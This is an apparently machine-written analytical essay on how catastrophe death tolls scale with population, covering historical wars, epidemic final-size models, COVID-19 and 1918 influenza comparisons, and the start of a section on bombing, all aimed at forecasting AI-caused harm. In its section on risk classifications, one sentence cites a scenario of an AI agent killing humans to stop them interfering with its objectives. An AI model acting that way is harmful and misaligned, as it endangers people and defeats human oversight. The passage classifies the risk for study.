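# Whether a catastrophe's death toll grows with the population it strikes, and what this means for AI-caused harm

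## What it means for a death toll to scale with population

A catastrophe's death toll can grow with the population it strikes, but how much it grows depends on how the catastrophe kills. A plague spreads from person to person, so it kills about twice as many people in a city of two million as in a city of one million, if people live and mix in the same way in both. An artillery barrage has a fixed number of guns, crews and shells. If a town doubles in size by spreading beyond the range of the guns, the barrage kills about as many people as before, but it kills more if the newcomers crowd into the streets under fire.

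Plague is a self-propagating harm, meaning that each victim or infected host can pass it on. The barrage is a capacity-limited harm, in which the available means, such as weapons, crews and transport, determine the toll.

Researchers who compare catastrophes from different centuries often scale up an old death toll in proportion to the growth in world population since then. Anyone who uses past wars and epidemics to estimate how many people artificial intelligence (AI) might kill has to decide whether to do the same. The decision is harder for AI because the reach of some AI-driven harms may depend on computing power, which does not grow in step with population.

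### Toll elasticity

Let D be the toll, the number of people an event kills, and let N be the population at risk, the people (or, in digital cases, the machines) that the mechanism could reach. The toll elasticity, b, is the percentage by which D rises when N rises by one percent and everything else stays the same, including the weapons or the pathogen, the duration and the medical care. In the notation of calculus, b = d ln D / d ln N. If b is constant over the range in question, an event that killed D people out of N would kill

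D′ = D × (N′/N)^b

people in a population of N′. With b = 0, a doubling of the population leaves the toll unchanged. With b = 0.5 it multiplies the toll by about 1.41, and with b = 1 it doubles it. Values above 1 are possible where a larger population also means more contacts per person.

Treating b as constant is a simplification. If a stock of weapons is large enough to kill everyone within reach, b is 1 until the population exceeds the number of people the weapons can kill, and then b falls towards 0.

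A death toll can grow in proportion to population without contagion. Drownings have an elasticity of about 1, because twice as many swimmers, each running the same small risk, means about twice as many deaths. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that a neighbour with COVID-19 raises a person's own chance of catching it, while a neighbour who drowns in a swimming pool doesn't raise anyone else's chance of drowning. His contrast is about how suddenly a toll can explode, since a thousand deaths in one outbreak are more common than a thousand linked drownings. It doesn't determine the elasticity of either toll.

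The choice of N matters as much as the choice of b. *Trends in European flood risk over the past 150 years* (2017) adjusts past flood losses for population growth within each flood's footprint. The footprint of a 1953 flood held 60% more people by 2011, so the adjusted toll of 2,930 implies about 1,830 actual deaths. World population more than doubled over the same years, so adjusting by world population would have produced a much larger figure. The footprint method still sets b to 1, but that is easier to defend for a flood covering the same streets than for a war on another continent.

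### A worked example

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 dead, and paired them with estimates of world population at the time. They adjusted each toll by multiplying it by the ratio of the 2015 population, 7.2 billion, to the population in the year of the event. This is the formula above with the whole world as the population at risk and b fixed at 1. Any adjustment of this kind assumes that b is 1, even if the person making it has no view on the mechanism.

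Two events show how much a scaled death toll depends on b. The An Lushan rebellion, which broke out against China's Tang dynasty in 755, killed 13 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, when the world's population was about 240 million. The Second World War killed 73 million when the population was about 2.31 billion. The table scales both tolls, and those of two other conflicts from the same data set, to a population of 7.2 billion under three values of b.

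| Event | Recorded toll (millions) | World population then (millions) | Toll at 7.2 billion, b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 38 | 202 | 38 | 227 | 1,352 |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 13 | 240 | 13 | 71 | 389 |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15.4 | 1,777 | 15.4 | 31 | 63 |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 | 2,307 | 73 | 129 | 228 |

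The Second World War is more than five times as deadly as the An Lushan rebellion when b = 0, but the rebellion is 1.7 times as deadly as the war when b = 1. Their scaled death tolls are equal, at roughly 174 million each, when b is about 0.76.

The rebellion's death toll is uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb list estimates from 8 to 36 million and add that the true number could be a tenth of 13 million. Taleb's later book cites 26 million. Historians long inferred the toll from Chinese tax censuses, and a census taken after a rebellion may have missed people because fewer surveyors and tax collectors were left to count them. If 8 million died, the rebellion overtakes the war only when b reaches about 0.98, but if 36 million died, it does so at about 0.31. If 1.3 million died, the adjusted toll is about 39 million even at b = 1, still far below the war's. Adjustment also multiplies errors, so at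 b = 1 every million deaths wrongly counted in the year 755 become 30 million in the adjusted figure.

Another weakness of the Three Kingdoms row is that it covers sixty years. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians often group old fighting under one name even though it never formed a single event. Scaled fully to today's population, the row's death toll is more than 1.3 billion.

### What adjustment does to the statistics of war

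Cirillo and Taleb had doubts about the adjustment they made. They used it for comparability with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had used adjusted tolls in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to argue that violence has declined over history. They wanted to show that even Pinker's kind of numbers do not establish a decline. But they warn that the method inflates past conflicts, and in support they quote *Book Review*, the psychologist Robert Epstein's review of Pinker's book in *Scientific American*. Epstein saw no reason to be content with a merely relative decrease. By that logic, he wrote, Pinker would be satisfied in 2050 if "a mere two million people" died in war in a world of nine billion.

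Adjusting for population makes great wars look far more frequent. The average gap between conflicts with at least 10 million dead falls from 133 years in the raw data to 52 years in the adjusted data. For conflicts with at least 50 million dead, it falls from about 346 years to 104. A forecaster who used the adjusted data as a base rate would expect conflicts of the larger size more than three times as often.

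The overall shape of the distribution changes much less. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the sizes of extreme events, to the tolls above a threshold. Far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding a toll x shrinks in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), so a larger shape parameter, ξ, means that the chance falls more slowly. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean. They estimated ξ at about 1.50 for the raw tolls, with a threshold of 25,000 deaths, and about 1.59 for the adjusted tolls, with the threshold raised to 145,000 to match. The standard errors are 0.12 and 0.13, so the difference could easily be noise.

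A chapter in Taleb's book, written with Cirillo, gives a wider gap, with ξ at about 1.59 for raw tolls and 1.87 for adjusted ones. Under the lower value, exceeding ten times a given toll is about 23% as likely as exceeding the toll itself; under the higher value, it is about 29% as likely. But both fits use the same threshold of 50,000 deaths. Multiplying the old tolls raises many small ancient conflicts above it, increasing the number of events in the fit from 307 to 524. Some of the change in ξ may therefore come from comparing different sets of wars.

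There is also reason to expect population adjustment to cause some real change in ξ. Multiplying every toll and the threshold by the same factor would leave ξ unchanged, but population adjustment multiplies a third-century toll by more than 35 and a 2010 toll by barely more than 1, which changes the spread of the tolls. A value of b between 0 and 1 would change the spread less. All four fits still put ξ well above 1, so the finding that a few enormous wars dominate the total holds with or without the adjustment.

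Cirillo and Taleb also use population to set an upper limit on death tolls, which is separate from the question of elasticity. No war can kill more people than are alive, so they capped the distribution at 7.2 billion, which makes its mean finite. They applied the cap to both raw and adjusted tolls, and ξ for the capped raw tolls is again about 1.50. A forecaster can therefore cap tolls at today's population without multiplying any past toll.

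Trends over time are more sensitive to whether deaths are adjusted for population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a study of wars between 1816 and 2007, reports no noticeable decline in severity when it uses raw battle deaths, and conflicting evidence when it adjusts them for population. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains that such disagreement is to be expected because the human population has grown so much in the past 200 years that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall, even if wars have not changed in absolute terms.

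### Cause, morality and correlation

Arguments over adjusting death tolls for population tend to mix a prediction about what a mechanism would do with a judgement about what matters. The prediction is about how many people would die if, for example, an army with the weapons of 755 fought the same campaign in a world thirty times as populous. According to Clauset, the toll would grow in proportion to population only if every individual contributed to the violence independently and with equal probability, wherever that person lived. Doubling the population of Canada would then proportionally raise the level of violence in a war in Yemen. Clauset finds little evidence that the sizes of real conflicts grow linearly with population, but accepts that population surely plays some part.

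In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker offers a causal argument for using proportions. He argues that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims holds steady while the population grows, something must have changed to keep the extra people safe. This is persuasive for homicide, where each additional person is both a possible killer and a possible victim. It is weaker for a single war. More people elsewhere in the world may bring more despots and so more wars, but they do not add to the deaths in a war already under way between two given armies. Toll elasticity covers only the size of an event, and the number of events may respond to population quite differently.

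Pinker uses the whole world's population as the denominator for practical reasons. Population figures for small territories in the distant past are unreliable, and a free choice between city, country and continent would make it too easy to manipulate the numbers. This rule is a sensible way to keep comparisons honest, but it isn't based on which people a Tang rebel army could reach.

The moral disagreement is over whether to judge violence by the number of victims or by their share of the population. Pinker argues that absolute numbers lead to absurdities. By that measure, halving a population while its rates of rape and murder stayed the same would be better than cutting those rates by a third, and every birth would be an evil, since any child may become a victim. He prefers to measure the chance that a person alive in a given era would become a victim. The historian Peter Turchin also favored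 rates, and wrote that only "a deeply innumerate person" could have made Epstein's objection. The economist Tyler Cowen, in remarks reprinted in The Dish's *Violence In The Absolute* (2011), said he might prefer a weighted average of the two measures, because the murder of six million Jews would not have been "half as violent" in a world with twice as many people.

None of these positions determines b. Suppose that a rebellion like An Lushan's is purely capacity-limited and kills 13 million people in any world with enough people. In 755 it killed 5.4% of humanity, and today it would kill 0.18%. Someone who weighs shares of the population will call the modern event thirty times milder, and someone who weighs lives will call the two equal, but both should forecast 13 million deaths. If b is 1 instead, both should forecast 389 million. Forecasting AI-caused harm therefore requires estimating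 b before applying any moral weighting.

Plotting historical tolls against world population does not measure b, because almost everything else changed too, including weapons, transport, the size of armies, the duration of the fighting and the care with which people counted the dead. The result also depends heavily on which wars in the table are compared. Between the First and the Second World War, the world population that Cirillo and Taleb use rose by 30% and the toll by a factor of nearly five, which would imply an elasticity of about 6. Between the Three Kingdoms wars and the First World War, population grew almost ninefold while the toll fell by more than half, which would imply an elasticity of about −0.4.

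The problem is worse over long periods, because population, the power of weapons and the links between societies grew together. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East today could in principle set off a world war. Epstein similarly objects to relying on history at all, because fewer and fewer people can now do more and more damage. A correlation between world population and war deaths would combine the effects of all these changes. Estimating b requires cases in which roughly the same pathogen or weapon struck populations of different sizes, or a model of the mechanism in place of such cases.

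### Published classifications of catastrophic risk

No standard classification sorts catastrophes by toll elasticity, though two come close. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the layers of defence that an extinction risk has to break through (prevention, response and resilience) and give each risk a label for each layer. Their labels for the response layer depend on how much damage occurs before anyone can react and on how large the biggest single jump in damage is:

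- A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, is already global when people first have a chance to respond.
- A leverage risk starts small and grows enormously in a few steps. Their example is nuclear war, which a few people in a chain of command could trigger.
- A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does.

For the resilience layer, the paper classifies risks that kill directly by how they could reach every person. A ubiquity risk, such as a gamma ray burst or a toxin spread through the atmosphere, is present everywhere that people could be. People carry a vector risk with them, as they carry an infection. An agency risk involves someone, human or machine, who deliberately tries to reach everybody. An engineered pandemic released by terrorists is both a cascading risk and a vector risk. An AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives is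 a leverage risk and an agency risk, though the paper adds that the growth in its power could also be a rapid cascade.

These labels show where a defence might work, but mechanisms with the same label can have quite different elasticities. Epidemics and escalating wars both count as cascading, but an epidemic's toll may grow with the number of people it can infect, while an escalating war's toll can be limited by the number of shells and soldiers available. A gamma ray burst does not spread from person to person, yet it has an elasticity of 1 because it kills the same share of people however many are alive. For agency risks, the label does not determine b at all, since the toll depends on the means available to the agent.

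*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues) sorts scenarios by the critical system that fails (food supply or the human body, for example), by the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and by how people fail to prevent or mitigate it. The spread mechanisms are closest to the contrast between plague and artillery, because they separate replicators, which copy themselves, from things such as dust and toxins, which can travel on wind and water without replicating. Replicators can be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology or a viral video. They can also combine with a human-built network, as when a pathogen travels through airports.

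A harm that involves a replicator can be self-propagating, but this does not determine its elasticity. A computer worm spreads among machines, so its reach depends on how many vulnerable machines exist and how they are connected. The number of people who die depends on what those machines control. Dust from an asteroid impact does not replicate, but if it ruins harvests everywhere, it may starve a roughly constant share of humanity, or a share that grows with population if a larger population has less food to spare.

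Both schemes also cover the most extreme events. If an event kills everyone, its toll equals the population, so its elasticity is 1 whatever the mechanism. Most catastrophes in the historical record left most people alive, as would many of those that AI might cause. For these, the elasticity b depends on which runs out first as the harm spreads, the people to reach or the means of reaching them.

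## Self-propagating harms: how an epidemic's toll depends on population and contact

An epidemic is usually limited by the number of people available to infect, not by the means of reaching them, because each new case can spread the disease further. Suppose that cases double every three days and that anyone can meet anyone else. A population of 8 billion has 8,000 times as many possible victims as one of 1 million, but the disease would take only 13 more doublings, or about 39 days, to reach the same share of the population.

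An outbreak can keep growing only if its reproduction number, R0, is above 1. R0 is the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population where nobody is immune. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If it is 0.5, each round of cases is on average half as large as the one before, and the outbreak soon dies out.

R0 depends on the population as well as the pathogen. Stier, Berman and Bettencourt (2020), in *COVID-19 attack rate increases with city size*, write it as β/γ, where 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious and β, the contact rate, is the number of contacts per day that can pass on the disease. The infectious period depends on physiology, while the contact rate depends on how people live.

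### The final-size equation

An epidemic ends before it reaches everyone, because infectious people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. The final size, z, is the share of the population that catches the disease over the whole epidemic.

Counting contacts gives its value. Over the whole epidemic, zN people catch the disease, and each makes on average R0 contacts close enough to pass it on. These R0 × z × N contacts fall on N people, so the average person receives R0 × z of them. If they fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0 z). The people who receive none are the share 1 − z who escape the disease, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 z), or

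z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Stier and colleagues derive the same equation from the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R) people. The number of susceptible people falls at a rate of βSI/N, so the logarithm of S falls at a rate of βI/N. Over the whole epidemic, that logarithm falls by β/N times the total time all cases spend infectious. Since zN people are each infectious for an average of 1/γ, the total time is zN/γ. N cancels, so the logarithm falls by R0 z, and the susceptible share drops from almost 1 to exp(−R0 z).

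Because z appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. The epidemic infects about 58% of the population if R0 is 1.5, 80% if R0 is 2 and 94% if R0 is 3.

If a share f of the people who catch the disease die of it, the toll is

D = f × z × N

If R0 is 2 and f is 1%, an epidemic kills about 8,000 people in a population of 1 million and about 64 million in a population of 8 billion. If f and R0 do not depend on N, z doesn't either, so the toll elasticity, b, is exactly 1.

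### Whether R0 rises with population

Epidemiologists usually make one of two assumptions about how contacts change with population. Under frequency-dependent transmission, each person has the same number of contacts however many people live nearby, so R0 is the same in a village and a city, and b is 1. Under density-dependent transmission, contacts per person rise in proportion to population density, and so does R0. If a town with an R0 of 1.5 doubles its population within the same boundaries, its R0 becomes 3. The share of people who catch the disease rises from 58% to 94%, so the toll grows 3.2-fold instead of doubling.

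There are possibilities in between. If R0 grows as N^δ, the final-size equation gives

b = 1 + δ × R0(1 − z) / (1 − R0(1 − z))

The fraction after δ is the percentage by which z rises when R0 rises by one percent. It shrinks as R0 grows, because an epidemic that already infects 94% of people has few left to infect. *On the scaling patterns of infectious disease incidence in cities* (2018) uses a model where contacts grow with city size, and similarly finds that population matters less for more transmissible diseases.

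*Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (2026) notes that the two assumptions are mathematically equivalent when population size is fixed, so a single epidemic in one city cannot show which is right. Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues (2011), in *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, collected comparisons between populations of different sizes. R0 for measles, whooping cough, diphtheria and scarlet fever was roughly the same in human populations of any size studied. For smallpox, the transmission rate between any two people fell in inverse proportion to population, which also keeps R0 constant.

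The age at which people catch a common childhood disease is another check on whether R0 rises with population. If it does, children in larger populations should catch the disease younger, because the average age at infection is roughly life expectancy divided by R0 when a disease is always present and leaves survivors immune. Ferrari and colleagues cite surveys of hepatitis B in populations ranging from a few hundred people to more than 10 million, and a study of rubella in Mexico's 31 states and its capital. Neither the surveys nor the study found that people in larger populations caught the disease earlier.

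The evidence from animals is more mixed. Leptospirosis in brushtail possums fits density-dependent transmission, as does a sexually transmitted mite in ladybirds, which mate more when they are crowded. Human contact, though, is limited by factors such as the hours in a day and the number of children in a classroom. Ferrari and colleagues simulated epidemics on networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals, with the same chance of transmission along every link. Transmission followed the density-dependent pattern across networks only when the average number of contacts grew in proportion to network size.

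### Contacts and epidemics in large cities

Mobile-phone records suggest that contacts per person rise slowly with city size. In *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012) mapped the calls of 1.6 million people in Portugal over 15 months. A city's total number of contacts grew with its population N as N^1.12, so contacts per person grew as N^0.12. The average resident of Lisbon (population about 500,000) had roughly twice as many contacts as the average resident of Lixa (population 4,000). The paper puts the increase at about 12% per person for each doubling of population, but an exponent of 0.12 gives about 9%. British landline records gave similar exponents for total contacts, between 1.08 and 1.14.

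*Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) reports about 10 contacts per user in São Paulo (population roughly 10 million) and 7 in Belém (about 1.3 million). Those two cities alone would imply an exponent of about 0.17. The result may depend on where researchers draw city boundaries. *Wandering in cities* (2015) notes that the Portuguese data are compatible with no increase in contacts per person under one European definition, although that definition leaves only nine cities to compare. Phone contacts are also only a proxy for the meetings that spread a respiratory disease.

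The table shows what these exponents would mean for an uncontrolled epidemic if R0 rose in step with phone contacts.

| How R0 changes with population | b if R0 = 1.5 | b if R0 = 2 | b if R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (frequency-dependent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grows as N^0.12 (Portuguese phone contacts) | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Grows as N (density-dependent) | 2.67 | 1.68 | 1.22 |

*Early pandemic COVID-19 case growth rates increase with city size* (Stier, Berman and Bettencourt, 2021) measured how quickly reported cases grew in US metropolitan areas from 14 to 24 March 2020, before lockdowns could have had much effect. The daily growth rate rose in proportion to population raised to a power between 0.11 and 0.20. City size explained only about a fifth of the variation between cities, and the study could not rule out that reported cases grew faster in larger cities because those cities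 expanded testing faster.

Their exponent describes the growth rate, which is proportional to R0 − 1, so R0 rises more slowly than the growth rate does. At a growth rate of 0.30 a day and their assumed infectious period of 4.5 days, R0 is 2.35. A growth-rate exponent of 0.16 then corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09 for R0, and to a b of about 1.04 if nobody had tried to stop the epidemic.

Case counts also point to a value slightly above 1. *On the Spatial Structure of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that confirmed cases per person rose by 6.5% with each doubling of a US metropolitan area's population, less than half the expected 15%. This gives an elasticity of about 1.09 for cases. *Urban Scaling of COVID-19 epidemics* (2020) compared US counties with cities in Brazil and Germany and rejected the hypothesis that contacts rise in proportion to population. Assuming a constant number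 of contacts fitted the data about as well as the paper's own model in Brazil and Germany, but less well in the United States.

*Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes* (McCulley, Mullachery and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 102 studies of city size and health, including six on the 1918 influenza pandemic. Those six found either a weak correlation between mortality and city size or slightly higher mortality in smaller cities. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, by contrast, were usually more common per person in larger cities.

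In comparisons between cities, b is close to 1 for respiratory epidemics. These comparisons are a less certain guide to the effect of world population growth, because that growth can add people to crowded cities or to remote villages.

### Outbreaks below, at and above the threshold

The final-size equation leaves out chance, which matters a great deal while an outbreak is small. In *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky analysed a version of the SIR model in which each outbreak starts with one case, and infections and recoveries occur at random.

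When R0 is below 1, the average outbreak has 1/(1 − R0) cases, counting the first. That is 2 cases if R0 is 0.5 and 10 if R0 is 0.9. The outbreak dies out long before it runs short of people to infect, so its average size doesn't depend on N, and b is 0 even though the disease is contagious.

When R0 is exactly 1, most outbreaks are tiny but a few are very large. The probability of an outbreak with n cases falls as n^(−3/2), up to some largest practical size, M, so the average size grows as M^(1/2). An outbreak that has infected M people in a population of N has lowered its reproduction number to about 1 − M/N. Putting that value into 1/(1 − R0), the formula for average size when R0 is below 1, gives N/M. The two estimates agree only if M grows as N^(2/3), which means the average size grows as N^(1/3). In simulations of populations from 1,000 to 1 billion, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky measured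 an exponent of 0.334.

When R0 is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or reaches a fixed share of the population. *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics* (Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, 2012) shows that an outbreak starting from a single case dies out early with probability 1/R0. If R0 is 2, half of such outbreaks die out early, whether the population is 1 million or 8 billion.

| Reproduction number | Quantity | Grows as | Factor from 1 million to 8 billion people | b |
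|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Average outbreak | No growth | 1 | 0 |
| Equal to 1 | Average outbreak | N^(1/3) | 20 | 1/3 |
| Equal to 1 | Largest outbreaks | N^(2/3) | 400 | 2/3 |
| Above 1 | Outbreaks that take off | N | 8,000 | 1 |

The intermediate values of b apply only in a narrow band around the threshold, and the band shrinks as N^(−1/3). It runs from an R0 of about 0.9 to about 1.1 in a population of 1,000, but would run from roughly 0.9995 to 1.0005 in a well-mixed population of 8 billion. A worldwide disease would almost never have an R0 that close to the threshold, so in this model b for the whole world is in practice either 0 or 1. Vaccines or distancing that lower the reproduction number from 2 to 0.9 therefore reduce the toll and also stop it from growing with population.

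Diseases that people keep catching from animals are an exception. *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface* (Singh, Schneider and Myers, 2013) models an infection that spreads among animals and repeatedly passes to people. If it spreads well enough among the animals, it can cause a large human outbreak even when R0 among humans is below 1. The number of human cases may then depend on how many animals there are and how many people live or work near them.

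### Separate communities, immunity and public response

In all these formulas, N is a population in which anyone can meet anyone else. Real populations consist of communities with weaker links between them. If 100 islands each hold 10,000 people and no boats travel between them, an epidemic with an R0 of 2 that starts on one island infects about 8,000 people. Settling another 100 such islands doubles the total population but infects no one else, so b is 0. If the population of every island doubles instead, so does the number of people infected, and b is 1.

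Now suppose that boats connect the islands and that each case has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sailing to another island while infectious. An epidemic on one island then produces 0.08 infectious travellers on average, so it usually stays where it began. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the epidemic produces eight such travellers. About half of them start an epidemic where they land, so each affected island infects about four others at first, and the disease can spread through most of the archipelago. Settling more islands now increases the toll, so more travel has moved b from near 0 to near 1 without any change in the pathogen.

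This is one reason few epidemics approach the final sizes the simple equation gives. *A novel geo-hierarchical population mobility model for spatial spreading of resurgent epidemics* examined outbreaks of influenza, measles, whooping cough and COVID-19. Large epidemics typically came in repeated waves, and most yearly outbreaks reached only a small share of an area's population. However, the COVID-19 figures cover only 2020, and the pandemic went on for years.

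Prior immunity can reduce the toll sharply. If R0 is 2 and 30% of people are already immune, the epidemic reaches about 36% of the population instead of 80%. No large epidemic can start if the immune share is above 1 − 1/R0, which is half when R0 is 2. But immunity changes the toll elasticity only if the immune share depends on population. A country with twice as many people and the same immune share will still have about twice as many deaths.

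Public response can change b, depending on what triggers the response. Suppose a government closes schools and workplaces after 1,000 deaths, and this pushes the reproduction number below 1. More people will die from infections that have already happened, but the final toll will be about the same whether the country has 5 million people or 50 million, so b is near 0 even though the disease could have spread through the whole country. If the government instead waits until hospitals are full, the death toll at which it acts grows with the number of hospital beds. Where beds are proportional to population, b stays near 1.

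People also change their behaviour without orders. They may stay at home once deaths nationwide reach a certain number, which is a smaller share of the population in a large country. Or they may do so only when someone they know falls ill, and the chance of that depends on the share of people affected.

The COVID-19 data are consistent with some effect of this kind. Stier and colleagues note that larger US cities adopted preventive measures sooner, and that the relationship between city size and the growth rate of cases was no longer detectable by the end of June 2020. *Scaling COVID-19 rates with population size in the United States* notes that the relationship with city size also changed during the pandemic in Brazil and in England and Wales. A comparison based on one month of data may therefore estimate b poorly for the whole pandemic.

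### Critical community size

Some diseases need a minimum population to persist, which is different from needing one to cause a deadly epidemic. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* distinguishes the conditions for a pathogen to invade a population, which depend on R0, from the conditions for it to persist there.

Measles is the standard example of a disease whose persistence depends on population size. It spreads so easily that an epidemic soon infects most of the susceptible children, and survivors are immune for life. Few children are then left to infect until enough have been born for another epidemic. A few chains of infection usually last through this period in a large city, but in a small town the last patient may recover before meeting another susceptible child, and measles disappears until a visitor brings it back.

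The critical community size is the population below which measles tends to disappear between epidemics. The statistician Maurice Bartlett put it at 300,000 to 400,000 people, according to McCulley and colleagues, who add that the threshold also depends on birth rates and vaccination coverage. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* uses Bartlett's definition of a disappearance, or "fade-out", as three or more weeks without a new case. *Measles on the Edge* describes fade-outs below the critical community size in pre-vaccination records from England and Wales between 1944 and 1964.

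A town of 20,000 is far below this size, but a measles epidemic there can still infect nearly every susceptible child. An epidemic in a similar town of 40,000 will infect roughly twice as many. The death toll of one epidemic therefore doesn't jump when a town passes 300,000 people, but measles is absent less often and the town depends less on larger places to reintroduce it. McCulley and colleagues report that measles epidemics tended to move from large "donor" cities to smaller towns nearby.

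A long absence of measles doesn't necessarily save lives over several decades either, because susceptible children accumulate in the meantime and the next epidemic can be larger. A town avoids these deaths only if the virus never returns or if vaccination arrives first.

### The Black Death, 1918 and COVID-19

Historically, the share of people killed has varied widely between pandemics. It would be constant if death tolls grew in proportion to population and everything else stayed the same. Historians commonly estimate that the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347, killed 30% to 60% of Europeans within about five years, although the surviving records are patchy.

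The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed a much smaller share of the population, but its toll is also uncertain. *Updating the accounts* (2002) traces how estimates rose from about 21.5 million deaths in the 1920s to between 24.7 and 39.3 million in 1991, and notes that the recorded figures probably leave out many deaths. *1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018), from the Dutch health research institute Nivel, gives 15 million deaths in 1918 and another 2.5 million in 1919, and describes totals above 25 million as unrealistic. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), by Marani, Katul and colleagues, uses 32 million, from a range of 20 to 100 million. The world had about 1.8 billion people, so the pandemic killed 1.0% of them by Nivel's count, 1.8% by Marani and colleagues' figure and 5.6% at the top of the range.

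The World Health Organization's annual data report, *World health statistics 2026* (2026), estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier trends, and they include deaths from disrupted health care. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 itself. The excess deaths equal about 0.28% of a world population of 7.9 billion.

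COVID-19 thus killed about as many people as the 1918 pandemic, by the lower estimates for 1918, in a world with more than four times the population. If the 1918 toll had grown in proportion to population, it would have reached between 77 million deaths, using Nivel's figure, and 140 million, using Marani and colleagues'. This comparison cannot show that b was near 0, because the viruses were different and doctors in 2020 had vaccines and intensive care that were unavailable in 1918. Governments also widely restricted contact. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths if COVID-19 had spread without constraint.

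The comparison with the Black Death has further problems. Plague bacteria kill a far larger share of untreated patients than either virus does. The 30–60% range also covers only Europe, where the toll is best known, and those deaths were a smaller share of the world's population.

### Epidemic intensity since 1600

Marani and colleagues studied a much larger set of epidemics and defined each one's intensity as its deaths divided by world population and by its duration in years. By this measure, 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year, and COVID-19 killed 0.33, based on reported deaths up to 2021. WHO's count of excess deaths, spread over four years, gives about 0.7 for COVID-19. The 1918 pandemic was therefore about 17 times as intense as COVID-19 based on reported deaths, or about 8 times based on excess deaths.

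They fitted a single statistical distribution to data on 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which have recorded death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments ended many of them. The distribution fits intensities spanning almost four orders of magnitude. In its upper tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely, so extreme epidemics are rare but not vanishingly rare.

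Dividing by population put epidemics from different centuries on a single curve, but this is at best weak evidence for a b of 1. World population grew only about fourfold between 1600 and 1945, while the intensities differ by a factor of almost 10,000. If tolls had not depended on population at all, intensities would have gradually fallen by a factor of about four, which could easily be hidden in so wide a spread. Marani and colleagues also assumed that the distribution stayed the same over time, so their fit does not measure b. They chose intensity over total deaths partly for statistical convenience, because total deaths cannot exceed the population.

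The number of new epidemics per year has varied as much as ninefold. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 pandemic would occur once every 91 years on average at the rate new epidemics appeared around 1918, but once every 400 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. If environmental change tripled the more recent rate, such an epidemic would occur once every 127 years. A larger population that expands further into wildlife habitats could therefore suffer more epidemics, even if each one killed the same share of people.

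### Whether medicine has offset larger and better-linked populations

The share of people killed fell from the Black Death to COVID-19, even though populations grew and became more closely linked by ships and aircraft. Wealth and living conditions affected death rates before modern medicine existed, so medicine, the obvious explanation for the fall, may not be the only one. Medical Xpress (2006) reports a study which found that death rates in the 1918 pandemic varied more than 39-fold between Denmark and central India. Doctors then had neither antibiotics nor an effective influenza vaccine. NEJM Clinician reports that excess mortality averaged 1.06% in national records from 27 countries.

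The 2006 report used the relationship between income and mortality in 1918 to estimate that a similar virus would have killed about 62 million people in 2004, only 4% of them in the developed world. That is more deaths than Nivel or Marani and colleagues count for 1918, so by this estimate higher incomes would not have fully offset population growth. The estimate may be too high, because it does not account for medicines invented after 1918.

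In the formula D = f × z × N, medicine lowers the fatality rate, f, and vaccines can also lower z. If everyone has the same access to them, they reduce the toll by the same proportion in small and large populations, so b remains 1. Medicine can therefore offset the extra deaths that come with population growth, but among populations with the same care, larger ones still have proportionally more deaths.

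A shortage of medicine could even push b above 1. One billion doses of a single-dose vaccine cover half of a population of 2 billion but only an eighth of a population of 8 billion, so the larger population would lose a greater share of its people. Supplies usually grow with population and wealth, but they may not grow fast enough during an emergency. WHO attributes the 2021 peak of 10.4 million excess deaths to more lethal variants and severe strain on health systems.

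## Capacity-limited harms: bombing, artillery and the limits set by weapons

An air raid ends when the bombers have dropped their loads, and killing more people takes more aircraft, crews and explosives. A larger target population does not give the attacker more of these, but it can still raise the death toll by putting more people under each bomb. The size of this effect depends on where the extra people live and how the attacker aims.

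### Tons delivered and deaths per ton

The toll of a bombing campaign is the product of two quantities:

D = tons delivered × deaths per ton

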